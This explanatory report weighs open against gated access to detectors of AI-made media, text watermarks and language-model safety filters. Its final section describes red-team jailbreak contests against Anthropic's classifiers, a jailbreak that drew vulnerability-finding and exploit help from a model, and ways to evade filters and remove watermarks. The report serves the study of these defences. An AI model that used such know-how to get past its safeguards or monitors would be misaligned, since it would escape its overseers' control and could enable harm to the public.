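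On 5 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would start watermarking eligible ChatGPT text in the EU over the following weeks. Business customers elsewhere can switch the watermark on for text they generate through the API. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that researchers and expert organisations can apply to use the detector, and that OpenAI decides case by case. The detector reports only whether it finds the watermark. OpenAI says it is keeping the detector off the public web because of "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives", and its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations.

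The published figures support that caution. At a target false-positive rate of 1%, the detector caught about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token passages. It did much worse on mathematics, where a writer has less choice of words. After a quarter of the words were changed, it caught only 17%.

Suppose a university checks 1,000 short psychology essays, and ChatGPT wrote 100 of them with the watermark on. At these rates, the detector would catch 80 of the 100 and wrongly flag nine of the other 900, so about one accusation in ten would be false. If the students who used ChatGPT had each changed a quarter of the words, the detector would catch 17 and still wrongly flag nine, and more than a third of the accusations would be false.

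Someone who changes a quarter of the words already evades the detector 83% of the time, so a public release could raise that rate by at most 17 percentage points. Access to the detector would be more useful to someone who wanted to change as little of the text as possible.

Anthropic has also limited access to its watermark detector. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (August 2026) explains that Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2024. In that article, Anthropic promised a detection API. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes the API as a private preview for regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups. It is also available to some companies that have to check Claude's output for their own legal compliance. Anthropic plans to widen access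 over time. It already lets anyone check the signed metadata on files that Claude makes.

Restricting the detector did not stop people from offering to remove the watermark. The copyright research centre CREATe reports that a developer, Guillaume Meyer, soon released a tool that he says removes it from Claude's text. StealthGPT makes the same claim for its rewriting service. But users can't easily tell whether these tools work without access to Anthropic's detector.

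All three companies are making their watermarking methods public or plan to, while controlling who can check for their own watermark. Google has released SynthID-Text as open source, so other developers can use it with their own keys, and OpenAI plans to open-source its method. Making the method public follows Kerckhoffs's principle, as long as the keys stay secret.

Restricting access to detectors hurts ordinary readers. *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* (Byrne, 2026) reported in December that Scott Aaronson, who proposed the Gumbel-max watermark and used to work at OpenAI, was "gratified" by the EU's law but "disappointed" that the public had no effective tools for checking text. *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (Ball, 2026) objects that the law is supposed to give people clear information, yet companies can comply by using detectors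 that most people can't access.

Some uses of a text watermark don't require public access to the detector. Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (*From Forensics to Ecosystems*, 2026) propose using watermarks to estimate how much AI-made material a website or publisher carries, instead of judging individual items. If a detector that catches 80% of watermarked text and wrongly flags 1% of other text flagged 9% of a site's articles, about 10% of them would be watermarked, since (9 − 1)/(80 − 1) is about 0.10. One research group with access could publish such an estimate without revealing the result for any article. The estimate would be too low if many writers had edited the watermarked text.

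### California's free detection tool

The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), or SB 942, requires providers of generators with more than a million monthly visitors or users to offer a free tool for checking whether their own systems created or altered an image, video or sound recording. The Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) amended the section that sets the starting date. Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.2* (2024) gives that date as 2 August 2026.

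The tool must report any provenance data it finds about the system that made the file, but not personal data. It must let people upload a file or submit a link. According to the text on FindLaw, the tool must also support an API, and the provider must collect user feedback on how well the tool works. An API would be equally useful to newsrooms checking many files and to adversaries testing altered copies automatically.

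The tool must be open to the public, except that a provider may reasonably restrict access if it faces "demonstrable risks" to its generator's security or integrity. The exception does not mention risks to the detector. A provider that restricted its detector because people were using it to strip watermarks would probably have to argue that the watermark is part of the generator's integrity. It would also need evidence of the risk. Milis and colleagues have made the most direct measurements of how much a detector's verdicts help people evade it, but they studied text watermarks.

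The Act doesn't cover text, although an earlier version did, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 942*. The Act also doesn't require anyone to build an artifact detector. A provider can comply by reading the signals it adds to its own media, and doesn't have to recognise a fake from an open-source generator that adds no signals.

### Article 50 and the Code of Practice

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act goes further by covering text. Providers must mark AI-made text, images, audio and video in a form that software can read, and make them detectable as AI-made. *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), from the international law firm Freshfields, explains that this duty took effect on 2 August 2026 for new systems and on 2 December for those already on the market.

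The Act does not prescribe methods. In June 2026, the European Commission published a code on how to comply, the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026). Signing it is voluntary (European Commission, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026), and following it is not conclusive proof of compliance with the law. According to Anthropic, the code has about 190 signatories, including several other major AI companies.

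Signatories generally have to put two marks on images, audio and video, signed metadata and an invisible watermark. They also have to provide a free way to detect each mark. If the public may see the material, the public must be able to use the detector. The Code allows three forms of release, which expose a watermark to very different degrees:

| Form of release | What an adversary could get from a watermark detector |
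|---|---|
| A public specification that anyone can implement | Usually everything needed to read the watermark |
| Software that runs on the user's own device | Usually full access, if the adversary can take the software apart |
| A cloud service that people query | Verdicts, or scores if the service returns them |

A provider can publish a specification for signed metadata at little risk. For a watermark with a secret key, the risk depends heavily on how much access to the detector the provider gives. In experiments by Milis and colleagues, full access made forgery far easier, while seeing only the detector's verdicts hardly helped. The Code addresses this indirectly by requiring good cybersecurity practice where uncontrolled access to a detector could weaken the marking. A provider that follows this rule will most likely offer watermark detection through a cloud service.

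Other parts of the Code limit how tightly a provider can control that service, because journalists, fact-checkers, researchers, schools and civil society groups must have free access with no cap on requests. An adversary who stole a reporter's password, like the state agency in Leibowicz and colleagues' example, could therefore make unlimited queries until the provider noticed.

Privacy rules make this harder to notice. The provider must delete each submitted file as soon as it has checked it, and may keep only minimal data, such as traffic logs, for a limited time to prevent abuse. Logs could show that one account had submitted 2,000 files in an hour, but they might not show whether these were versions of one picture or a newsroom's archive. Trend Micro learned about planned attacks from the queries that criminals sent it. Providers who follow the Code will learn less from theirs, though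 the deletion rule also protects journalists who check leaked footage.

The Code makes an exception for text. Signatories have to watermark text of more than 200 tokens, but they may restrict the detector to verified experts, because text watermarks are less reliable and could mislead people. OpenAI's and Anthropic's access rules closely match this exception. The exception ends once a more reliable method becomes the state of the art.

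Signatories have no obligations for artifact detectors, which the Code calls forensic detection. Bontcheva and colleagues judged these detectors not mature enough to meet the Act's quality requirements. A provider may add one to identify its own output after someone has removed the marks, and may limit the results to verified experts. The law thus requires public access to the kind of detector whose results seem to help adversaries least, and lets providers withhold the kind that attackers have defeated most thoroughly. But the stated reason is again reliability, not concern that release would increase evasion.

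There is also a practical reason to regulate watermarks first. Susser and colleagues point out that a watermark depends on cooperation between the provider and whoever checks for it, while an artifact detector looks for imperfections that providers are constantly trying to remove. A regulator can order a company to add a readable signal, but can't sensibly order it to leave those imperfections in place.

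The Code also makes it harder to abandon a compromised watermark. A provider may retire a detector only if it supplies a replacement that works at least as well and still detects media marked earlier. If a secret key leaks, the provider can use a new one for later output, but it must keep some way of detecting the old mark, even though anyone with the leaked key can forge it.

By 2 February 2027, signatories must also make their watermark detectors work together, so that nobody has to try each company's detector in turn. They can share one detector, agree on a standard way to pass queries along, or embed a public "signpost" that indicates which detector to use. Freshfields notes that the second draft would have required a publicly readable watermark in all audio, images and video, and that the final Code makes this only one option. Providers therefore don't have to use a watermark that every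 adversary can read. A signpost reveals less, and removing it may leave the private watermark in place.

### Motives behind the decisions

The law explains the timing of some releases better than changes in the technology do. In 2024, OpenAI considered its text watermark trivial to get around and did not release it. In 2026, it released a watermark that rewording or translation still mostly removes, and made it standard only in the EU, where the law requires one. Anthropic also cites EU law as its reason for watermarking, but it applies the mark worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit it by region.

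Google's decision to open its image checks to the public is better evidence that a company with private data thought the risk acceptable. Google had watched testers use the detector for six months, and the EU's Code did not yet exist. But California had already passed its law, so Google knew it would soon need a public tool. It also had a commercial interest in making SynthID a standard that other companies would adopt, as OpenAI later did.

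Restrictions on detectors are just as hard to interpret. Nvidia may limit access to its video detector to protect it from attackers, to sell it to broadcasters, or because it makes too many mistakes for general use. Of the main developers, Google has been the most explicit about evasion. Its engineers expected that publishing the SynthID decoder would make the watermark easy to remove, and Google has kept the decoder private while letting the public see its results.

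A company that opens a watermark checker to the public could measure the effect by recording how much of its own output circulates without a watermark before and after the opening. It could then compare those figures with the same figures for output whose watermark the public still can't check. Neither Google nor OpenAI published such figures when it opened its image checker.

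## The arguments for open, gated and graded access

People who argue about release lack figures from the companies that run detectors, so they have to combine laboratory results with judgements about who uses detectors and who attacks them. Supporters of gating want developers to limit access to vetted people or to monitored, rate-limited queries. Supporters of openness want developers to publish the weights so that anyone can run, test and improve a detector. Others would grade access, giving stronger detectors to fewer people.

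### The case for gating

Lyu told Gradient Flow that there is an imbalance of information between researchers who detect fakes and forgers, because researchers usually publish the details of their algorithms and forgers usually don't. Lyu told the US Congress in *Online Imposters and Disinformation* (2019) that "malicious attackers seem to have an upper-hand", since they can adjust their generators whenever a new detection method is published. Gating reduces that advantage. But Lyu did not ask Congress to keep detectors secret. He proposed controls on publicly funded research on technology such as deepfakes, and he blamed freely shared code for making deepfakes easy to produce.

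Keeping a detector secret can be useful even if the secrecy doesn't last. A detector that stays secret for the three weeks before an election can help protect that election, even if someone copies it a month later. But it protects only the people who can use it during those weeks.

Gating can also be worthwhile without stopping the best adversaries, because most adversaries use tools that other people build. Leibowicz and colleagues concede that if academics stopped publishing their best detectors, intelligence services could still steal or recreate them. But the student in their example could no longer use those detectors to make a more realistic video editor, so the propagandist and the school bully who rely on such tools would not benefit either. Leibowicz and colleagues think that someone who believes there are many such users might reasonably accept slower research to hinder them. The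 weakness of this argument is that the same users can get tools elsewhere, such as a generator that a company like Meituan has trained against its own detector.

A developer can immediately withdraw access to a hosted detector but cannot recall a published model once people have downloaded it. Even sharing the weights with a few partners is risky, because the developer can't know whether an adversary has broken into a partner's systems. Honest users also have an interest in developers being able to withdraw detectors. *TRIED*, by anlen and Wojciak, sets out criteria for judging detectors developed by the human rights organisation WITNESS. It recommends that developers remove tools from public access once maintenance stops, since outdated detectors give misleading results.

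Supporters of openness can reply that hosted tools sometimes disappear while people still need them. Researchers told anlen and Wojciak that free or cheap detectors tend to become more expensive once they have many users, which hurts fact-checkers who depend on them. A downloaded copy keeps working, and someone other than the original developer can update it.

Young and colleagues give a reason to guard the best detectors most closely. The better a detector performs, the more people trust it, and the more damage it does when it misses a fake. Major newsrooms, for example, could publish a fake because it passed a detector they rely on.

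### The case for openness

Releasing a detector adds little risk if adversaries can already practise on a good surrogate. In the attack experiments, surrogates sometimes worked nearly as well as full access and sometimes hardly worked at all. The argument for open release is therefore strongest for a detector built from a public model and standard training data, and weaker for one with unusual training data or an unfamiliar design.

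Publication also lets researchers test a detector properly. When everyone has the same detector, researchers can repeat each other's attacks exactly and don't depend on a company's private checking service. Deng and colleagues set out this argument in their review of watermarks for 3-D scenes, although they oppose relying on public detectors for security. Four of the six systems in the review used a public detector. Deng and colleagues object that routine tests, such as cropping and compression, leave out an adversary who uses the detector to plan an attack, and they want any evaluation of a public detector to include one. They also reject watermarks that have no secret key and rely only on hiding the detector. They favour a key combined with a service that limits each authenticated user's queries.

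Publishing a shared test is an alternative to publishing the detector. *Introducing the MNW Benchmark for AI Forensics* (Roca, Postiglione and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection from Microsoft, Northwestern University and WITNESS with more than 50,000 images, videos and sound recordings. It includes 250 images altered to fool detectors, as well as real cases that journalists and human rights defenders had sent to experts. The owner of a private detector can run it on the collection and publish the results without letting anyone else use the detector.

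The collection contains only 250 images from each image generator and ten videos from each video generator, partly to make it less useful for training. But Roca and colleagues can't prevent a company from training on it, so they advise organisations not to use it when choosing a commercial detector. A buyer needs to test the detector on material that the seller hasn't seen, which requires access to the detector but not to its weights.

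Outside testing is especially important for finding errors that affect some groups more than others. According to anlen and Wojciak, experts found that the datasets used for popular deepfake detectors contained mostly white faces, and that detectors were more likely to label nonwhite faces as fake. Many tools are also trained mainly on English and Spanish speech.

Finding such a bias can take more queries than a gated service allows. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of genuine recordings in English and 3% in Hausa. With 100 recordings in each language, an auditor would expect one false alarm in English and three in Hausa, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 in each, the expected numbers are 10 and 30, much stronger evidence of bias. Those 2,000 queries would take 20 days at 100 a day, the limit Hive set in Ali's image test. A gated service could solve this by giving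 auditors a higher limit.

Correcting the bias is harder without the weights. WITNESS received a suspected walkie-talkie recording from the civil war in Sudan, and detectors could not reach a conclusion about it because radio speech often has different frequencies from the recordings in their training data. A local university could add radio recordings and retrain a published model itself, but it would have to persuade the owner of a hosted detector to do so. Retraining on field material substantially improved the open detectors in Deepfake-Eval-2024, so the ability to retrain is a real advantage of publishing weights.

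A downloaded detector can also work offline, and a journalist can use it to check leaked footage without sending the footage to anyone. People with unreliable connections or material that is dangerous to share may be unable to use a hosted service even if they have permission.

Leibowicz and colleagues accept that too much secrecy would harm research. They expect that if developers share too little, fewer people will study detection, most defenders will miss the latest advances, and few will keep up with new generators. They suggest that researchers share models privately, as many already do with datasets, but with closer monitoring. Established laboratories would then keep some of the benefits of sharing, although students and independent researchers might still struggle to get access.

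### When a detector's verdict becomes an accusation

Someone accused because of a detector's verdict has a separate reason to want access. They may be unable to show that the verdict was wrong without knowing what the detector measures and how often it makes mistakes.

Susser and colleagues consider how a court might handle watermark evidence. Lawyers would have to explain what the result means, experts could challenge it, and a judge would oversee the process. Susser and colleagues acknowledge that courts can also give forensic evidence too much weight, but they think a court is better equipped than most institutions to interpret a statistical result. A professor who learns that an essay has a 68% chance of containing AI text may conclude that the student cheated. Susser and colleagues also warn that text detectors could wrongly flag English learners more often than others.

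A court could let an expert for the accused examine the detector in confidence, which would meet the need for scrutiny without making the detector public. A student in a disciplinary hearing may have no right to such an examination and no money for an expert. Publishing the detector would help the student, but the university could also refuse to treat the detector's result as proof.

Gating is harder to defend when someone accused on the basis of a detector's output sees only its verdict. To challenge that verdict, they need at least the score, the threshold and the false-positive rate on similar material. The detector's owner could provide these in a disputed case and still hide scores from ordinary users. This would give an adversary far less information than a service that returns scores for every upload.

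### "Goldilocks exposure"

Leibowicz and colleagues advise developers to aim for "goldilocks exposure", a level of access that lets defenders keep up without giving adversaries everything. They reason that "Every time a detector is used, it becomes less likely to be effective". They propose that a few trusted organisations share the strongest detectors and use them sparingly, mainly on material that could affect millions of people or to compile statistics. Civil society organisations would give journalists and others monitored access to weaker versions, with limits on the number of queries.

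Suppose a regional newspaper receives a recording in which a minister appears to order police to fire on a crowd. A reporter could first check it with the weaker detector. Because of the harm the recording could do, the hub would also send it to specialists with stronger detectors, even if the weaker one found nothing suspicious. The newspaper would get an answer about the recording without access to the strongest detector.

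The scheme works less well if the weaker detector is a smaller copy of the stronger one. In the attack experiments, evasion transferred best between detectors with similar designs or training, so a forger could practise on the weaker detector and often evade both. To prevent this, developers would have to build the two separately, which costs more.

A developer could also grade access by time and publish each detector once its replacement was ready. Researchers could then study a real detector without giving adversaries the one in use. But if the replacement were only a retrained version of the old detector, adversaries could use the published one as an excellent surrogate for the new one.

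Young and colleagues recommend tighter control for artifact detectors, with access only for trusted partners through a rate-limited service that does not disclose confidence scores. Restricting the service to known partners would keep an adversary from using many accounts to get around the limit. They also recommend adversarial training before anyone else uses a detector, which reduced the success rate of black-box attacks from 41% to 2% in Microsoft's experiments. They expect this training to stop less sophisticated attackers, but the figures don't show how well the detector would withstand someone who had its weights. For public watermark checkers, they call for extra safeguards first, such as multiple watermarks or unique keys.

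A service that returns only verdicts would not satisfy anlen and Wojciak, who object to labels such as "real" and "fake" because such labels convey false confidence and imply that all AI-made material is deceptive. They want detectors to explain which parts of a file look manipulated and what might have made the result unreliable. Fact-checkers told them that confidence scores are hard to interpret, so withholding the scores may matter less than withholding the explanation.

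These recommendations conflict less than they seem to. To make evasion harder, anlen and Wojciak would withhold a detector's source code and the specific patterns it looks for, but they would still describe its purpose and the types of media it can handle. A warning that background music makes a result unreliable helps a journalist and gives a forger little information they couldn't guess. A map of the suspicious parts of an image, like the one on Google's SynthID Detector website, is more useful to both. A service could therefore give everyone the warning and reserve the map for vetted users.

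Susser and colleagues argue that the detection dilemma is serious mainly when people judge individual items. They propose estimating only the overall share of synthetic material, which would avoid much of the conflict over access but would not help a journalist who needs to check a single video.

### Fair access

Restricting access to detectors often excludes the people with the fewest alternatives. WITNESS uses the term "detection equity gap" for the difference between what detectors can do technically and how useful they are in practice. It finds the gap widest in the "Global Majority", which broadly covers Africa, Asia, Latin America and other regions outside the richest countries. The AI principles in WITNESS (2023) include making detectors accessible to those who need them most.

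But access alone can make matters worse. WITNESS (2021) describes a video from Myanmar, released after the military coup, in which a detained politician said he had given gold and cash to Aung San Suu Kyi. His face and voice seemed distorted, so people tested the video with an online detector, which labeled it fake with more than 90% confidence. WITNESS thinks it probably wasn't a deepfake. The people who ran the test did not know when such detectors fail and had no expert to consult. WITNESS concluded that open tools without support are "more dangerous than useful".

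WITNESS nevertheless does not want to leave access entirely to vetting bodies. In early 2021, it and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, held focus groups of 12 to 15 people on the detection dilemma. The participants were journalists, fact-checkers, activists and community leaders who had attended earlier WITNESS meetings on Brazil and sub-Saharan Africa. Many leaned towards controlled access through an intermediary, but they also wanted open tools for vulnerable and poorly funded groups. WITNESS summarised their view as "controlled AND open" access.

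One reason was distrust of the intermediaries. Local people may not trust the dominant media company that outsiders might see as the obvious choice, and the company may have ties to the government. A reporter investigating that government might then have to ask one of its allies for help. The participants were a small group selected by WITNESS, so their views may not be typical, but they identified a problem that attack experiments can't measure.

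Leibowicz and colleagues also worry about gatekeeping. They want hubs to share access as widely as possible but to risk losing their own access if they vet people badly. These incentives conflict because a hub that admits a forger could lose the detector for everyone it serves, but may suffer no penalty for rejecting an honest community radio station. Hubs are therefore likely to be too strict unless someone also checks whom they turn away. Leibowicz and colleagues add that poorer countries could end up with little access if nobody pays for vetting and forensic help there. They note that some people might prefer this unequal access to open detectors that have become useless everywhere, but argue for working towards fair access instead.

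Another approach is to give people access to experts instead of detectors. Since March 2023, WITNESS has run the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which sends suspicious media from journalists, fact-checkers and civil society groups to forensic specialists. In a case from Mexico, journalists had tested a genuine photograph and a deepfake with several public detectors and got conflicting results, and one detector flagged the genuine photograph. The specialists had better tools and reached a firm conclusion. In a case from Ghana, they noticed that their own detector had wrongly flagged a recording of the president.

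This arrangement exposes the detectors very little, because the person who submits a file gets an expert's explanation and can't quickly try hundreds of altered versions. It also depends on scarce specialists, some of whom declined files too low in quality for a reliable result. Northwestern University has offered journalists a detection service since July 2024. Roca and colleagues list users including the BBC, CNN, *The New York Times* and Agence France-Presse. These are large Western organisations, but the list is only a selection, so it doesn't show how many smaller newsrooms use the service.

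Some barriers would remain even if developers published every detector. One fact-checker could not use a voice tool because it required programming in Python. In a case from Sudan, specialists struggled because their tool could not process the local language. Poor video quality can make a detector fail, whoever runs it. These examples come from cases that the Rapid Response Force analysed between March 2023 and April 2025 and from interviews with fact-checkers and specialists. They do not establish how often such problems occur.

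### Where the sides disagree

Much of the dispute is over how much a release increases evasion. Supporters of gating expect a large increase, while supporters of openness expect a small one because adversaries already have surrogate detectors. The best evidence comes from experiments that compare levels of access. For example, a developer deciding whether to release scores or verdicts needs an experiment that compares the two. The most useful tests would use the detectors that newsrooms and platforms rely on, which usually requires the owners' cooperation.

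The sides also differ on how quickly developers can replace a detector. Suppose adversaries need two weeks to learn to evade a released detector, after which evasion is 30 percentage points higher until a replacement arrives. The average increase is 15 points if the developer replaces the detector every four weeks, and about 29 points if it does so once a year. This assumes that the old evasions stop working on the replacement, which researchers can test by running old fakes through the new detector. Maintenance records would show how often developers update their detectors. Those records matter most for public-interest tools, since anlen and Wojciak point out that a lack of money can limit updates.

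Laboratory experiments can't show how many adversaries adapt to a released detector, because the researchers set out to evade it. Better evidence would come from query logs, seized computers, purchases of evasion software, and comparisons of fakes from before and after a release. Since one app can serve many people, the share of fakes made with evasion methods is a better measure than the number of adversaries who adapt.

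The remaining disagreement is about who is harmed by exclusion. In a hypothetical example, people with access to a gated detector check 20% of harmful fakes and catch 80% of those, or 16% of the total. If the developer publishes the detector, people check 60% of the fakes, but evasion lowers the catch rate to 50%, so they catch 30% of the total. With these numbers, people catch more fakes with publication than with gating as long as the catch rate stays above about 27%. On a platform that already scans every upload, however, publication can't increase the share of fakes checked, so any added evasion means fewer fakes are caught.

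Wider use would also bring more false alarms, and people without forensic training may be more likely to believe them. To estimate these harms and the benefits, researchers need to know how many suspicious items local newsrooms check, how long they wait for an answer, and how often vetting bodies reject honest applicants. Even with those figures, the people setting access rules would have to decide what is fair, because a policy that catches the most fakes overall could leave some countries with almost no protection.

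## Publishing jailbreak filters and other safety classifiers

Developers of language models face a similar choice about whether to publish the filters that stop those models from giving dangerous help. A jailbreak is an input designed to get past a model's safeguards, for instance to make the model explain how to make a chemical weapon. Developers train their models to refuse such requests, but the training sometimes fails, so many also run a safety classifier, a model that screens for harmful content. Evading the classifier means getting it to label a harmful request or answer as harmless.

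A safety classifier can check the user's request before it reaches the model, or check the model's answer. An output filter can check the answer as the model writes it and stop it partway. Some newer filters check the request and the answer together, because an answer that looks innocent alone may be easier to recognise as harmful beside the request that produced it.

### Filters that anyone can download

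Several large companies publish the weights of general-purpose filters. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for reasoning models, includes these:

| Filter | Developer | Sizes, in billions of parameters | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | Meta | 12 | 2025 |
| ShieldGemma | Google | 2 and 9 | 2024 |
| Qwen3Guard | Alibaba | 0.6, 4 and 8 | 2025 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI | 20 | 2025 |

Llama Guard dates from 2023, and OpenAI also offers a 120-billion-parameter version of its filter. *PGuard*, a November 2026 paper on a new filter, still uses Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard as the standard of comparison, so newer versions don't seem to have replaced them.

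Qwen3Guard has two forms, one that classifies a complete request or answer and one that updates its classification with every token (*SalamahBench*, 2026). Both can label text "controversial" as well as safe or unsafe. Operators can choose a strict mode, which treats controversial text as unsafe, or a loose mode, which lets it through. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the filter has the best results on 8 of 14 public English benchmarks. These benchmarks use fixed texts, which are an easier test than an attacker who keeps rewording a request until it passes.

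The operator of OpenAI's filter instead gives it a written policy along with the text to check, and the filter returns a verdict and its reasoning. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) gives the examples of a gaming forum that wants to find posts about cheating and a review site that wants to find fake reviews. Either could change its rules without retraining the filter. The operator can also keep the policy private while the weights are public, which makes the policy a little like the key in Kerckhoffs's principle. But an attacker can easily guess what a policy on weapons forbids, and then practise evading the filter on the public weights.

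OpenAI says in its announcement that gpt-oss-safeguard can be less accurate than a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples, and that it takes too much time and computing power to run on everything a large platform receives. OpenAI avoids the second problem in its own products by using small, fast classifiers to choose what a slower one should examine.

OpenAI released the filter partly to get feedback from researchers. When it added ready-made policies for protecting teenagers, it gave a broader reason in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026). It had published capable models and thought developers should also have the tools to make them safe.

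OpenAI developed the release with ROOST, which McKay, in *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*, describes as a $27 million non-profit building open-source safety infrastructure. ROOST's chief technology officer, Vinay Rao, said in OpenAI's announcement that organisations "deserve to freely study, modify and use critical safety technologies". This argument is strongest for a small forum that can't afford to build its own filter, or for one whose members write in a language that commercial filters handle badly. Open filters also help researchers. *SalamahBench*, for example, used Qwen3Guard in a safety evaluation of Arabic language models.

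It is less clear how closely the published filter resembles the one OpenAI uses. ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* (2025) calls the published filter "one of the core components of OpenAI's safety stack". OpenAI calls it an open-weight version of an approach developed for an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, which it hasn't published. On one moderation test, the difference between the two was not statistically significant, and on another, Safety Reasoner did slightly better. The published filter may be a good surrogate for the private one, though filters with similar accuracy can make different mistakes. Practicing on an open filter probably helps attackers most against closed filters with similar designs and training, as it did with image detectors.

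A published filter protects an operator from its users. It can't protect others from an operator who runs an open-weight language model on their own computer, because that operator can leave the filter out and has no need to evade it.

### A published method with private weights

Anthropic has published the method behind its filters against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but not the filters' weights. The method, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), starts with a "constitution", a written list of what the filter should allow and block. For example, the list allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Claude uses the list to write many example requests and answers. The developers then add variety by translating the examples and rewriting some in the style of known jailbreaks, and train the filters on the result. When Anthropic learns of a new kind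 of attack, it can revise the constitution and generate new examples.

In an automated test with 10,000 jailbreak prompts, 86% succeeded against a version of Claude without the filters and 4.4% against one with them. Anthropic also paid people to attack a prototype. Over two months, 183 participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. None found one, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

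In February 2025, Anthropic opened an improved version of its jailbreak filter to the public for a week. The filter guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and participants had to get the model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats over about 3,700 hours. Four of them got answers to all eight questions, all in the last two days. One used a universal jailbreak, and another used one that Anthropic considered borderline universal. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

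The challenge was a good test of a closed filter that anyone could query, but it was easier than a real attack. Participants could use an automatic grader to check whether an answer was detailed enough to count as harmful, which a real attacker could find out only by trying to follow it. Anthropic also left the filter unchanged all week and did not act against participants who kept triggering it. On the other hand, the challenge lasted only a week, and a state programme could spend far more than 3,700 hours. The challenge also doesn't show how much releasing the weights would have helped attackers, because no participant had them.

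### Later versions

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested four successive filter designs. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The exchange filter reads the request and answer together. The last two designs send only suspicious exchanges to a filter that needs more computing power.

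| Design | Red-team attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts | Share of ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| Exchange filter | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage filter | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

The production version looks nearly four times as robust as the previous generation, but that estimate is based on a single vulnerability. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The designs also guarded different Claude models, although the team doubts that this made much difference.

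Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the production version in about 1,700 hours, but one may have existed. Bounty participants had not found one for the two-stage filter either, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. Bounty results can therefore make a filter look safer than it is against the most capable attackers.

The production system in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* first uses a probe, a simple classifier that reads the internal activity of the model it guards. About 5.5% of traffic goes on to a second filter made from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model. The paper reports that the system adds about 1% to computation, compared with 23.7% for the original system.

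Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with filters meant to block dangerous cybersecurity work. Amazon researchers found a way to get the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. On 12 June, after learning of their findings, the US government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), by 30 June it had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. The new classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

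Anthropic says several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, so the jailbreak gave an attacker little beyond what was already available. This is the same kind of comparison as added evasion, with existing tools as the baseline.

Outside tests suggest that filters have improved but vary widely between companies. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 11 known jailbreaks worked on Fable 5 on its first day, compared with 91 on Claude Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. The suspension cut the tests short, so 11 is a minimum, and the count does not measure how serious each jailbreak was. In July, the research organisation FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would need to spend to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. In its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safeguards of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol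 held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for less than $300. All four models are hosted, so keeping a filter on the developer's own servers is not enough to make it strong.

Outsiders may not know whether a private filter is on. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes Anthropic's disclosure that its bioweapon filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Publishing the filters' weights would not have revealed this. Outsiders would have needed an auditor with access to the company's systems.

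On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

### How a filter differs from a media detector

Safety classifiers and artifact detectors are similar software, but people use them in very different circumstances, which affects the downsides of publishing them and who would benefit.

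| | Filter on a hosted language model | Detector of synthetic media |
|---|---|---|
| Does the defender see each attempt? | Yes, every request goes through the provider | Only if the detector is hosted |
| Can the defender ban accounts? | Yes, though attackers can open new ones | Only accounts on the service that hosts the detector or the upload |
| How fast can the defender change it? | Within weeks, for all users at once | As fast if hosted, but downloaded copies stay as they are |
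| Must the evading input still do its job? | Yes, the model has to understand it and give a useful answer | Yes, but the fake only has to convince a viewer |
| How much harm can one miss do? | Usually little, but potentially many deaths | Usually limited, though one fake can sway an election or ruin a life |
| Who needs to run it? | The provider, and developers who host their own models | Journalists, platforms, courts and the public |

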